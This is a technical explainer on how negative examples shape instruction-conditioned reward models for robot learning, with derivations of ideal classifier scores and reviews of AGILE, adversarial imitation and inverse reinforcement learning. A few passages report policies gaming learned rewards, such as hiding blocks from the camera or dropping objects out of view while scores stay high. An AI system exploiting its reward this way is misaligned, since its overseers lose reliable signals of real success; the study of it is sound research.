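# Negative examples for training instruction-conditioned reward models: where they come from and what they teach

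## What a negative example is and why the training set lacks them

An instruction-conditioned reward model is a learned function that scores how well an agent's behaviour satisfies an instruction in ordinary language. Its inputs are the instruction and a record of the behaviour, which may be a single observed state, a series of camera images or a whole video. Researchers use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning, where an agent tries different actions and gradually favours those that earned more. The agent may act in a grid on a screen, a physics simulator, or a laboratory with a real robot arm.

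Learning the reward is useful because writing it by hand gets harder as the instruction language grows. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) uses the instruction "build an L-like shape from red blocks", which many arrangements satisfy, in different places and orientations. To reward an agent in code for following such instructions, a designer needs an interpreter that can check any sentence of the language against any state of the world. Bahdanau and colleagues instead trained a reward model on examples of finished tasks.

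Training an instruction-conditioned reward model requires negative examples, which show behaviour that does not satisfy the instruction, as well as examples of finished tasks. Robot datasets contain few negative examples, so builders have to find or make them, and the ones they choose largely determine what the reward measures.

### From a score to a trained policy

A robot arm told to "open the middle drawer" of a cabinet may open that drawer, open the top one, pull the middle one halfway and stop, or touch nothing. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran this task in simulation and on a physical arm. They count a success when the middle drawer opens at least 54 mm. If the task fails and the robot pulls the top drawer more than 20 mm further out, they count a wrong-object failure, meaning the right action on an object the instruction did not name.

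The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. One attempt produces a trajectory, the sequence of observations from start to finish, with or without the actions, and a trajectory that comes from running a policy is a rollout. Training on a learned reward is a loop. The policy attempts the task, the reward model scores the rollout, and an optimiser adjusts the policy so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, write the goal of this loop as

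$$\phi^* = \arg\max_{\phi} \; \mathbb{E}\big[R_\theta(o_{1:T};\, c)\big]$$

where *c* is the instruction, *o* stands for the observations at steps 1 to *T* of a rollout, *R* is the reward model with its learned parameters θ, and φ stands for the parameters of the policy that produces the rollouts. The expression contains no term for whether the drawer opened. If the model gives the top drawer a high score, opening the top drawer is good behaviour as far as the optimiser is concerned.

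Reward models differ in what they return. Bahdanau and colleagues' model outputs a probability that the current state satisfies the instruction, and the policy earns a reward of 1 at each step where that probability exceeds one half. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) grades a whole video from 1 to 5, and *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) estimates progress and success at every frame. On real hardware, training with the larger RoboReward model as the only source of reward raised a robot arm's success at pulling out a drawer from 10% of 20 trials to 80%, compared with 90% for an arm trained on a human judge's rewards.

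### Positives, negatives and the loss

A negative example pairs an instruction with behaviour labelled as not satisfying it, whereas in a positive example the behaviour is labelled as satisfying the instruction. The label applies to the pair, so one video can be both. A recording of the top drawer opening is a positive example for "open the top drawer" and a negative example for "open the middle drawer".

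The halfway drawer is a near-miss, meaning behaviour that comes close to satisfying the instruction, and how to label it is partly a matter of convention. It fails under the 54 mm rule. The rubric in Lee and colleagues has intermediate scores: 2 for a small but insufficient change, 3 for good progress that violates major requirements, and 4 for missing a single minor requirement. The halfway drawer could arguably get a 2 or a 3, so someone has to choose the label before training starts.

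With two labels, the usual training objective is the two-class cross-entropy loss. For each example, the model pays the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. Write *D(c, s)* for the model's probability that state *s* satisfies instruction *c*, *P* for the positives and *N* for the negatives. Then

$$L(D) = \mathbb{E}_{(c,s)\sim P}\big[-\log D(c,s)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(c,s)\sim N}\big[-\log\big(1 - D(c,s)\big)\big]$$

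Suppose the model gives a score of 0.9 to the open middle drawer, which is a positive example. The loss is −log 0.9, about 0.11. If the model also gives 0.9 to the open top drawer, a negative example for this instruction, the loss for that example is −log 0.1, about 2.30. Training reduces the total loss by lowering the top-drawer score.

*Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Saharia and colleagues, 2020) uses the same loss but replaces *s* with the whole trajectory. Its grid-world instructions include "pick up a box in front of you", which can't be checked from the final view alone because it depends on where the agent started. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) uses a weighted version that multiplies the success term by η, the share of successes among all trajectories, and the failure term by 1 − η. The plain form above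 is equivalent to setting η to one half.

Without negatives, the second term disappears and the loss is the average of −log *D* over the positives. Each term in that average is at least zero, and is zero exactly when *D* is 1, so a function that returns 1 for every instruction and every state achieves the lowest possible loss. It gives the open middle drawer, the open top drawer, the half-open drawer and the motionless arm the same perfect score, so training a policy on these scores would not steer it towards any one of them. A model that tells the four apart could also reach zero loss, but the loss doesn't favour it over the constant function.

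In practice, a network pretrained at large scale may still keep some useful distinctions. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of 114 methods, *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, that any distinction the labels do not teach can only come from pretraining or from other data.

Progress labels vary within a single successful video, so a model can't fit them with a constant score. Robometer's target for frame *t* of an expert demonstration with *T* frames is *t/T*. On successful demonstrations alone, however, a score that rises with elapsed time matches these labels whether or not it has anything to do with drawers. Robometer also trains a separate success output, with target 0 on every frame before the last and 1 on the last. The earlier frames act as negatives within a successful video and teach the model to tell finished from unfinished, but their targets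 don't depend on which drawer the instruction named.

Coverage also matters because a policy in training does not stay near the examples its reward model saw. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) describes policies that reach unfamiliar states which the classifier wrongly scores as successes, and attributes the extent of the problem to how the builder supplies the negatives. According to the paper, only negatives that cover the entire state space rule the problem out, and nobody can collect such a set for a real kitchen.

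### Why demonstration collections hold so few failures

Open X-Embodiment is the natural source of training pairs. It pools about one million real-robot demonstrations on 22 kinds of robot, each a video with an instruction attached. Lee and colleagues built their training set from up to 1,200 episodes per dataset in the pool and gave every episode a 5, the top score, reasoning that a demonstration is by definition a success. A model can't learn what should lower a score from labels that never vary. For the drawer robot, such a collection might include many videos of drawers opening as requested and none of the wrong drawer opening.

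To measure the effect of this shortage of negatives, Lee and colleagues trained their smaller model on these successes plus RoboArena, a set of robot trials that includes real failures and scores from human evaluators. On their benchmark, the model's grades were off by an average of 1.450 points on a 1-to-5 scale. The error fell to 0.845 when they added negatives made from the successful videos. The real failures helped only on RoboArena's own trials, where the two models were about equally accurate (0.797 and 0.806), and RoboArena covers a single robot platform. The gap elsewhere probably overstates the benefit of the manufactured negatives somewhat, since much of the benchmark consists of examples made the same way, though people checked each one. Even so, a model that is off by 1.45 points could confuse a completed task with a partial one.

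In the survey, Liang and colleagues describe the widely used DROID and BridgeData sets as mostly successes too. They name RoboMIND as an exception, with about 5,000 failures from human-operated robots and notes on what caused each one. That is equal to about half a percent of the number of demonstrations in Open X-Embodiment, which has a million.

Tian and colleagues trace the shortage of negative examples to two causes. First, robot data accumulates only as fast as a physical machine can move, and deliberate failures risk damaging the hardware. Second, people collect most of this data to teach robots by imitation, so they discard examples of bad behaviour.

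The second cause may matter more, judging by *Rollout then Recycle* (2026), a release that keeps every real-robot recording from a benchmark of seven policies on twelve tasks. Of its 3,118 policy rollouts, 2,288 (73.4%) are failures. The release also contains 600 human demonstrations, all labeled "successful".

Even when failed attempts are kept, they are harder to label than successes. Progress labels for a successful demonstration can be generated automatically by drawing a straight line from 0 to 1. In a failed attempt, the robot might pull a drawer halfway out, knock it shut and start again, so someone has to label the recording frame by frame. In the Robometer paper, Liang and colleagues call such labels expensive and hard to obtain, and they leave the progress value blank for failures that lack one. They still get some use from these recordings by training the model to rank a success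 above a failure at the same instruction, which doesn't require a progress value for the failure.

### Four sources of negatives

Builders can get negative examples in four ways. They can let the policy attempt the task and label its attempts negative. They can pair a real trajectory with an instruction from another trajectory, which makes a swapped-instruction negative. They can turn a successful demonstration into a near-miss by cutting the video short or by rewriting its instruction so that it no longer quite fits, as Lee and colleagues did. Or they can record failures, whether these happen on their own or are staged on a robot or in a simulator.

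These sources supply different outcomes for the instruction "open the middle drawer". The entries below are inferred from how each method works, so a particular dataset may do better or worse.

| Source of negatives | Middle drawer open | Top drawer open | Middle drawer halfway | Nothing touched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's own attempts | Yes, with the wrong label | If the policy does it | If the policy does it | Yes, mainly early in training |
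| Swapped instructions | Only if two instructions mean the same thing | Yes, if the data has a top-drawer demonstration | No | Drawers untouched, but the arm is busy with another task |
| Near-misses from successes | Only if the cut comes too late | Yes, by changing which drawer the instruction names | Yes, by cutting the video | Yes, by cutting it earlier |
| Recorded or staged failures | Only through a labelling slip | If someone records or stages it | If someone records or stages it | If someone records or stages it |

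The column for the open middle drawer should be empty because that outcome is a success. Cutting the end off a successful video may not produce a negative if the recording runs past the end of the task. Liang and colleagues found datasets in which the operator kept recording for several frames after finishing, so a video without its last moments still shows the completed task. The problem is worse with the policy's own attempts. Labelling all 3,118 rollouts in *Rollout then Recycle* negative would mislabel 724 successes, nearly one in four.

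The other columns matter because, as Liang and colleagues write in their survey, a model judging success can reject only the failed endings that its negatives cover. Swapped instructions alone give it no examples of half-open drawers. Simulation gives the most control over coverage. *DenseReward* (2026) includes 2,303 successes from one simulator alongside 9,923 staged failures, split about equally among collisions, misses, falls and jittery motion, with no category for opening the wrong drawer.

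### Two errors with one name

If a robot successfully opens the middle drawer but the training data labels the attempt a failure, the example is a mislabelled success. Bahdanau and colleagues and Żołna and colleagues both call this a false negative. The error is in the data before the model is trained.

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same term for a mistake of the finished model, in which a correct trajectory earns no reward. For example, the robot opens the middle drawer and the model returns a score near zero. Mislabelled successes can cause this. Żołna and colleagues point out that once a policy gets good, its successes can end up with rewards as low as its failures, because training keeps presenting those successes as negatives. A success can also score low for reasons unrelated to labels, for instance when the robot opens the drawer in a way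 that no demonstration showed.

The finished model can also make the opposite mistake, a false positive, by scoring behaviour that does not satisfy the instruction as if it did. Robometer's published training recipe treats a success probability above 0.6 as a completed task. On one set of drawer rollouts, Luo and colleagues found that 89% of the wrong-object failures passed this test, compared with only 73% of the successes. The model was therefore both rewarding the wrong drawer and missing some successes. Testing on positives alone would have shown only the missed successes, because measuring a false positive rate requires examples of failure.

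"False negative" can mean a reward the agent misses or a success mislabelled as a negative in the training data, and confusing the two leads to bad decisions. Huang and colleagues conclude from experiments in three game-like environments that false positives harm a learning agent more than false negatives do, which is plausible for occasional missed rewards. But a reader could take that as permission to leave mislabelled successes in the training data. Żołna and colleagues tested that situation in a grid world, where the reward came from a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell expert examples from the agent's own. With the agent's successes left among the negatives, the standard method failed to solve any of their four levels.

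## What the reward measures under each choice of negatives

For any set of positives and negatives, calculus gives the score that each pair of instruction and trajectory must receive to minimize the two-class cross-entropy loss. Real training only approaches this ideal score, which depends entirely on which examples the builder put in each class. With the same drawer demonstrations as positives, different negatives make the reward measure quite different things, some of which have little to do with whether the right drawer opened.

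### The ideal classifier

Take one instruction *c* and one trajectory *τ*. Let *p*₊ be the probability of drawing that pair from the positives, and *p*₋ the probability of drawing it from the negatives. (For video, which varies continuously, these are probability densities.) The pair contributes this much to the loss:

$$-p_+\log D \;-\; p_-\log(1-D)$$

Suppose the network is flexible enough to output any value for this pair without disturbing its output for any other. Then minimising each contribution separately minimises the whole loss. The derivative with respect to *D* is −*p*₊/*D* + *p*₋/(1 − *D*), and setting it to zero gives

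$$D^* = \frac{p_+}{p_+ + p_-} = \frac{r}{1+r}, \qquad r = \frac{p_+}{p_-}$$

Here *r* is the density ratio, which measures how many times as likely the pair is among the positives as among the negatives. A pair three times as likely among the positives scores 0.75. A pair equally likely in both classes scores 0.5, one that occurs only among the positives scores 1, and one that occurs only among the negatives scores 0. The score depends only on *r*, so replacing the negatives while keeping the positives changes *p*₋ and therefore the meaning of every score.

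The ideal score also depends on the ratio of negatives to positives. In the lecture slides *NCE and its Generalizations*, Gutmann derives the same result for *n* positives and *m* negatives, with the ratio of the two counts as an extra factor. With *k* negatives for each positive, the ideal score becomes *r*/(*r* + *k*). The weight η in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* similarly multiplies the odds by η/(1 − η).

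Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proved the formula in 2014 for a classifier that separates real data from the output of a generator network. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, carried the idea over to imitation. Their discriminator separates an expert's state-action pairs from the policy's, and the policy trains to make the two indistinguishable. They show that the best achievable classification loss equals, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of pairs, a measure of difference that is zero only when the distributions coincide. (They train *D* to be high on the policy's samples, so anyone comparing formulas has to replace *D* with 1 − *D*.)

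Contrastive learning, which trains a model to tell true pairs from artificial ones, builds on an older method. In *Noise-contrastive estimation*, Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010) fitted statistical models by using logistic regression to distinguish observed data from noise they had generated. Recent papers still use the underlying relationship between a classifier's output and the ratio of the two densities. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) restates it as a lemma that the ideal classifier's log-odds equal log *r*, where *r* is the density ratio. *DexDICE* (2026) trains two classifiers against one pool of unlabelled data and converts each output *C* to *C*/(1 − *C*) to get the density ratio its method needs.

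### Two drawers with shuffled instructions

Suppose a dataset has only two instructions, "open the middle drawer" and "open the top drawer". They are equally common, and the demonstrator always opens the named drawer. The builder makes negatives by shuffling, which pairs each video with an instruction drawn at random from the whole dataset, sometimes the video's own.

| Instruction | Drawer opened | Share of positives | Share of negatives | Ideal score |
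|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | Middle | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Middle | Top | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Top | Top | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Top | Middle | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |

A perfect success scores 2/3 because half the shuffled pairs are correct by chance. If the builder never pairs a video with its own instruction when making negatives, the negatives contain no correct pairs and a success scores 1. Chance matches matter less as the number of instructions grows. With *n* equally common instructions, and videos that each satisfy only one of them, a success scores *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 0.999 for the 990 instructions in one of Bahdanau and colleagues' grid-world tasks.

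With shuffled instructions, the score measures association, meaning how much more often the instruction and the trajectory occur together than they would by chance. Levy and Goldberg derived this for pairs of neighbouring words in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*. They found that the ideal score, before the sigmoid turns it into a probability, is the pair's pointwise mutual information minus log *k*, where *k* is the number of negatives per positive. Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of the ratio between how often two things occur together and how often they would if they were independent. For a matched drawer pair it is log 2, so with one negative per positive the ideal probability is 2/3.

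With four negatives per positive, the same matched pair scores 1/3. In this two-drawer world, combining that ratio with Bahdanau and colleagues' reward threshold of one half would give no reward for correctly following the instruction.

Association also depends on how common each instruction is. Suppose 90% of the demonstrations open the top drawer and 10% open the middle one. With one shuffled negative per positive, opening the top drawer on request scores 0.9/(0.9 + 0.81), or 0.53, while opening the middle drawer on request scores 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or 0.91. Although the robot does equally well in both cases, a policy trained on both instructions earns more reward for opening the middle drawer because that instruction is rarer.

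Anything that occurs with the instruction counts towards association. If a blue mug stood on the cabinet during every middle-drawer demonstration and during no other, a network could reach the lowest loss by looking for the mug instead of the drawer. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) reports a speech experiment that shows how much such cues can matter. They trained a model to pick the true continuation of a recording out of a set of alternatives, then measured how well its internal features identified speech sounds. Accuracy was 57.3% when the alternatives came from other recordings by a mixture of speakers, and 64.6% when they came from other recordings by the same speaker. Probably the speaker's voice was enough to rule out most of the mixed alternatives, so the model had less need to learn the sounds.

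The speech model used InfoNCE, a softmax loss in which the network picks the one true match from a list instead of labelling each pair separately. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) points out that this loss determines the density ratio only up to a multiplicative constant. In *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the list contains possible future states for a given state and action, and the ideal score includes an arbitrary factor that depends on that state and action. Since the agent chooses the action, it can raise its score through this factor without getting closer to the goal. The paper adds a penalty to discourage this.

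For a reward model, the analogous mistake is to hold a video fixed and list candidate instructions, because the arbitrary factor then depends on the video, which the policy controls. Holding the instruction fixed and listing candidate videos avoids this, because a factor that depends only on the instruction can't change which video scores highest. The two-class loss leaves no such factor in either case.

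### Rollouts as negatives, alone and mixed with swaps

Now let the negatives be the policy's own attempts, each paired with the instruction the policy was following. Assume the policy succeeds a fraction *p* of the time, and that its successes look just like the expert's. If *q* is the expert's probability of producing a particular successful trajectory, the policy's probability of producing it is *pq*, and the ideal score is

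$$D^* = \frac{q}{q + pq} = \frac{1}{1+p}$$

Failures score 0 because the demonstrations contain none. A success scores 0.87 when the policy succeeds 15% of the time and 0.5 when it always succeeds, so the same behaviour scores lower as the policy's other attempts improve.

How much this hurts depends on how the builder turns *D* into a reward. Under Bahdanau and colleagues' threshold of 0.5, an ideal classifier would still reward successes at any *p* below 1. But at *p* = 0.95 it scores them at 0.513, so an underestimate of 0.02 removes the reward. Bahdanau and colleagues discard the policy's highest-scoring samples before training on the rest. When this works, it keeps most successes out of the negatives. Żołna and colleagues instead use −log(1 − *D*) as the reward. For an ideal classifier, a success then earns log(1 + 1/*p*), which falls from 2.04 at *p* = 0.15 to 0.69 at *p* = 1.

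The fading is not a defect in adversarial imitation as originally conceived. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that their game ends with the classifier at one half everywhere, and Ho and Ermon describe the discriminator as a local cost function that steers the policy's next step towards expert-like behaviour. On the more complex of their simulated-body tasks, their method almost always reached at least 70% of expert performance. None of those tasks involved an instruction, and nobody needed the discriminator afterwards. If a reward model is to be kept, or reused on a new policy, its scores need to mean the same thing at the end of training as at the start.

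A second problem arises near *p* = 1. Even an ideal classifier scores successes at 0.5 and failures at 0 only while the negatives include some failures. If the policy opens the right drawer every time and the builder trains only on its latest rollouts, no negative shows the wrong drawer any more. Keeping older rollouts in the buffer delays this. It also slows the fading, because *p* in the formula is then the average success rate across the buffer.

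Adding swapped-instruction negatives helps with both problems. Let half the negatives be rollouts and the other half be swaps that exclude the true instruction. As long as no trajectory satisfies two instructions, the swaps contain no successes. Only the rollouts put successes among the negatives, at half their former weight:

$$D^* = \frac{1}{1+p/2}$$

| Policy's success rate *p* | Success scored with rollouts only | Success scored with half rollouts, half swaps |
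|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The score now stops falling at 2/3, above the threshold of one half. The swaps also keep the score for the wrong drawer at 0 however good the policy becomes. The swaps exclude the true instruction, whereas shuffling the two-drawer data at random sometimes pairs a clip with its true instruction by accident, which lowers the score to 0.57 at *p* = 1.

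More generally, if rollouts make up a share *w* of the negatives, a success scores 1/(1 + *wp*). A smaller *w* raises this score but leaves fewer examples of the mistakes this particular policy makes. For example, if the policy has learned to nudge the drawer a few millimetres and stop, only its rollouts will contain that behaviour.

Żołna and colleagues also train some discriminators separately and add up their rewards. One discriminator compares the agent's trajectories with the expert's when every instruction is replaced by a blank. Its density ratio measures whether a trajectory looks like the expert carrying out some task. A robot told to open the middle drawer would score as well by neatly opening the top one as by obeying, so this reward can only supplement one that depends on the instruction.

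### Unfinished clips as the only negatives

When every negative is a successful video cut short and paired with its original instruction, a complete middle-drawer video with "open the middle drawer" in the two-drawer data occurs only among the positives, so it scores 1. A clip that stops early occurs only among the negatives, so it scores 0. No pair in either class shows the wrong drawer, because cutting a video doesn't change which drawer it shows.

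A network can therefore reach zero loss by detecting whether a drawer has come fully open, without using the instruction. Checking which drawer the instruction named takes an extra step and doesn't lower the loss further, so a network trained from scratch may well not learn to do it.

Żołna and colleagues argue that the loss of their Done Detector, a discriminator of this kind, forces it to attend to both the trajectory and the instruction, but this depends on the data. If the dataset also contained the instruction "move the gripper to the cabinet", a clip of the arm arriving at the cabinet would be finished under that instruction and unfinished under "open the middle drawer", so no function of the video alone could fit both labels. Similar overlaps can arise in their grid world, where an agent on its way to the yellow key may pass the red ball, and a clip cut at that moment could look like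 a finished "go to the red ball". The two-drawer data contain no such overlaps, so their argument fails there.

### Outcomes with no defined score

If a pair never occurs in either class, *p*₊ and *p*₋ are both zero and the formula gives 0/0. Goodfellow and colleagues note in their proof that the discriminator need not be defined there, which is harmless for their purposes because the pair contributes nothing to the loss. For a reward model, such pairs are often the ones that matter most, because the network still returns a number for them and the policy receives that number as reward.

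The table gives the ideal score of each drawer outcome when the instruction is "open the middle drawer" and the positives are the two-drawer demonstrations. "Depends" means the score is 0 if the outcome occurs among the negatives and undefined if it doesn't.

| Negatives | Middle drawer open | Top drawer open | Middle drawer halfway | Nothing touched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations with shuffled instructions | 2/3 | 0 | Undefined | Undefined |
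| Policy rollouts | 1/(1 + *p*) | Depends | Depends | Depends |
| Half rollouts, half swaps that exclude the true instruction | 1/(1 + *p*/2) | 0 | Depends | Depends |
| Unfinished clips | 1 | Undefined | 0 | 0 |
| Recorded or staged failures | 1 | Depends | Depends | Depends |

The entries for the unfinished clips give them slightly too much credit. A clip cut before the arm moves is very short, but a robot that never moves produces a full-length video. If the network's input includes the video's length, the reward for a robot that never moves is undefined as well.

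In the undefined cells, the score depends on how the network interpolates and extrapolates from its training examples. With shuffled instructions, every training example shows a fully open drawer, and the classes differ only in which drawer is open. The network will plausibly score a half-open middle drawer close to a full success, because the correct drawer is moving. With unfinished clips, a network that ignores the instruction gives a fully open top drawer a 1, because it looks finished.

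Neither guess is certain, because pretraining may supply the missing distinction and the training loss is the same either way. Before a policy drifts towards an undefined outcome that happens to score well, a test on recorded failures of the missing kind, such as Luo and colleagues' wrong-drawer rollouts, can show whether the reward model makes the distinction.

Two sources of negatives can fill each other's gaps. Demonstrations with swapped instructions define the score for opening the top drawer, and unfinished clips define the scores for opening the drawer halfway and for leaving the cabinet untouched, so a training set with both defines the scores for all four outcomes. It still doesn't define a score for opening both drawers at once, or for opening the middle drawer and then shutting it.

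### Where real training departs from the ideal

The formula assumes unlimited data. In a real dataset no two videos are identical, so each rollout pair occurs once, as a negative, and each demonstration pair occurs once, as a positive. A network that memorised them all would score the demonstrations 1 and the rollouts 0 whatever the value of *p*. Scores like 0.87 can only come from a network that gives similar videos similar scores. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that training the discriminator to its optimum on a finite dataset would overfit, and in their experiments they take one discriminator step for each generator step. Ho and Ermon similarly note that exactly matching a finite sample of expert data would forbid the policy from visiting any state-action pair missing from that sample.

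Shuffled instructions are less prone to this, because each video appears in both classes. Over many random shuffles, half of a two-drawer video's negatives pair it with its own instruction, so even a network that memorised every video would converge to an output of 2/3 for the matched pair.

Real networks can't set every score independently, either. Levy and Goldberg show that when word vectors are too small to fit all the ideal scores at once, errors on frequent pairs hurt the training objective more than errors on rare ones, so training leaves larger errors on the rare pairs. With one negative per positive, their 100-dimensional vectors ended 31.4% away from the best possible value of the objective, and their 1,000-dimensional vectors ended 7.4% away. This suggests that a reward model's scores are least reliable for instructions with few demonstrations.

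The assumption most likely to fail is that the policy's successes look like the expert's. Suppose the demonstrators grasped the drawer handle from above in 90% of their videos and from the side in 10%, while the policy does the reverse. With rollouts as negatives and *p* = 0.15, a success scores 0.98 if the grasp is from above and 0.43 if it is from the side. At *p* = 1 the scores are 0.9 and 0.1. All these attempts opened the right drawer, so by the end of training the reward measures grasping style. Żołna and colleagues describe the same tendency for a perfect agent, where the discriminator can lower its loss only by fitting quirks of the expert's demonstrations.

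Shuffling the instructions on the demonstrations removes this problem, since both grasps are then as common among the negatives as among the positives. Success with either grasp scores 2/3. However, the policy's own trajectories never appear in training, so if the policy develops a third grasp, the score for that grasp is undefined.

The ideal classifier also gives a builder a way to check for style. If the policy's successes really do look like the expert's, the lowest possible loss is

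$$\log(1+p) + p\,\log\frac{1+p}{p}$$

This is 0.45 at *p* = 0.15 and 1.39 at *p* = 1. If the loss on held-out videos is clearly below this value, the classifier has found some difference between expert and policy other than success. To use this check, someone has to estimate *p* by judging a sample of rollouts by hand.

Finally, the demonstrations may contain mistakes. Suppose that when told to open the middle drawer, the demonstrators accidentally opened the top one 5% of the time. A policy in training opens the middle drawer in 90% of its attempts and the top one in 2%. With the policy's rollouts as negatives, opening the middle drawer scores 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or 0.51, and opening the top one scores 0.05/(0.05 + 0.02), or 0.71. The wrong drawer scores higher because the policy opens it less often than the demonstrators did, so the reward pushes the policy to make this mistake more often.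 With negatives made by randomly shuffling instructions, the same demonstrations would give the wrong drawer a score of only 0.09.

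## The policy's own attempts and the successes hidden among them

A policy in training supplies negatives without extra data collection. Each rollout starts from an instruction, and nearly all rollouts fail early in training, so a builder can label them all negative without watching any. As the policy improves, more of those labels are wrong. To keep using rollouts, the builder then has to find the successes among them or change the reward model's training so that the wrong labels do less damage.

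### A buffer that follows the policy

Bahdanau and colleagues call their system AGILE, short for Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples. Its policy receives an instruction and a starting state and acts for 30 steps. Each state it reaches goes into a buffer, paired with the instruction. The buffer holds the most recent 100,000 pairs, or about 3,300 episodes. Meanwhile, a separate process trains the reward model on batches drawn half from examples of finished tasks, labelled positive, and half from the buffer, labelled negative. The latest version of this model supplies the policy's reward.

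Using the policy's rollouts as negatives keeps correcting the reward model on the behaviour it has to score. In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2019) trained a reward model without this correction, on simulated trajectories labelled with the true reward, then trained a policy on the model's scores. In a lifting task, the policy dropped the object while the gripper was out of the camera's view, and the score stayed high. In a stacking task, it moved the arm so that the camera could not see any blocks. With rollouts as negatives, frames like these would enter the buffer and the next updates would lower their scores.

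### Demonstrations minus the policy's behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from demonstrations to a reward that would explain them, and it too needs the policy's behaviour for contrast. Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019), in *From Language to Goals*, applied the maximum-entropy version to instructions. This version assumes that a demonstrator is exponentially more likely to produce a trajectory the more reward it earns:

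$$p_\theta(\tau \mid c) = \frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau,\,c)}}{Z_\theta(c)}$$

Here *R* is the total reward of the trajectory, and *Z* sums the numerator over every possible trajectory so that the probabilities add up to 1. Training makes the demonstrations as probable as possible. The numerator rewards the model for raising *R* on the demonstrations. The denominator penalises it for raising *R* anywhere else, mostly on the trajectories that currently have the highest reward, which are the ones that a policy optimising this reward would produce. The gradient of the log-probability is therefore a difference:

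$$\sum_{s,a}\big(\mu_{\text{demo}}(s,a) - \mu_\theta(s,a)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\, r_\theta(o(s), a, c)$$

The symbol μ stands for how often the demonstrations, or the best policy for the current reward, take action *a* in state *s*. (Fu and colleagues write it as ρ, which is unrelated to the ρ in AGILE.) Suppose the demonstrators always open the middle drawer when asked to, while the current policy opens it 40% of the time and opens the top drawer the other 60%. The update raises the reward for the open middle drawer with weight 0.6 and lowers the reward for the open top drawer with the same weight.

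Here too, the policy's successes lower the reward for success, but successes in the demonstrations raise it, and the two effects cancel. When the policy matches the demonstrators, every difference between them is zero and the reward stops changing, whereas a classifier trained on rollouts keeps lowering its score for success towards one half.

Fu and colleagues tested this on 1,413 tasks in 76 simulated house layouts, with instructions such as "go to the fruit bowl" or "move the cup to the bed" and ten demonstrations per task. They solved each house by dynamic programming to get μ exactly. This requires a complete map, but only during training, since the finished reward takes an image, an action and the instruction. They compared the learned reward with a classifier trained against the policy's behaviour, using the same exact solver, and with a model fitted directly to the true reward as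 an upper bound.

| Reward | Success on training tasks | New tasks, familiar houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | 66.9% | 51.9% | 36.4% |
| Classifier, exact solver | 66.9% | 49.8% | 28.3% |
| Fitted to the true reward | 86.1% | 74.1% | 65.7% |

The two learned rewards perform equally well in the training houses, but the classifier does worse in new ones. This was expected, because a discriminator's output is not the true reward. The reward learned with exact subtraction still had errors, and often gave the agent credit for carrying an object to the right place without putting it down.

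These success rates also depend on the exact solver. With an ordinary trial-and-error learner, the inverse-reinforcement-learning reward led to 8.0% success on the training tasks, and even the model fitted to the true reward led to only 7.5%, because the agent hardly ever completed a task by chance. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals* (Zhou and Small, 2020) used an adversarial form of the method, in which the policy and the reward train against each other. To help the reward generalise, it used a learned generator to relabel trajectories with other goals.

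### Discarding the highest-scoring attempts

The best-known remedy for mislabelled successes comes from AGILE, which Bahdanau and colleagues developed in GridLU, a 5 × 5 grid of blocks in three shapes and three colours. The agent moves around the grid, picks up a block and drops it elsewhere. One task, GridLU-Relations, has 990 instructions such as "put a red circle north of a blue square", written in a formal notation, where "north of" means in the next cell north. The positives are images of finished grids paired with their instructions, without the steps that led to them. The negatives come from the replay buffer, and the reward model is trained with binary cross-entropy.

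The agent receives its thresholded reward at every step, so it earns the most by finishing quickly and then leaving the grid alone. A good policy therefore fills the buffer with finished grids. If it completes the task at the eighth state of a 30-state episode and changes nothing afterwards, 23 of the 30 pairs, or 77%, are successes mislabelled as negatives.

To filter out the hidden successes, AGILE assumes that the reward model already scores successes higher than failures. Before each update, it draws more pairs from the buffer than it needs, ranks them by *D(c, s)*, discards the highest-scoring ones and trains on the rest. The fraction it keeps is the anticipated negative rate, ρ.

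The batch size in GridLU is 256, so each update needs 128 positives and 128 negatives. With ρ = 25%, the procedure has to draw 512 pairs, discard the 384 with the highest scores and keep 128. The published pseudocode instead draws 256/(2 × (1 − ρ)) pairs, or about 171, which would leave about 43 after three-quarters are discarded. The same pseudocode keeps 128 pairs after the cut, which would require ρ in place of 1 − ρ, so the printed formula is probably a mistake.

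Anyone who copied it literally would train on three positives for every negative. By the formula for unequal classes, a state would then receive reward even if it were nearly three times as likely among the negatives as among the positives.

How well the rule works depends on how many of the 512 pairs really are successes. The table assumes a perfect ranking, in which every success scores above every failure.

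| Successes among the 512 pairs | Successes left among the 128 negatives | Failures discarded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (0%) | 0 | 384 of 512 |
| 256 (50%) | 0 | 128 of 256 |
| 384 (75%) | 0 | 0 of 128 |
| 448 (87.5%) | 64 | 0 of 64 |

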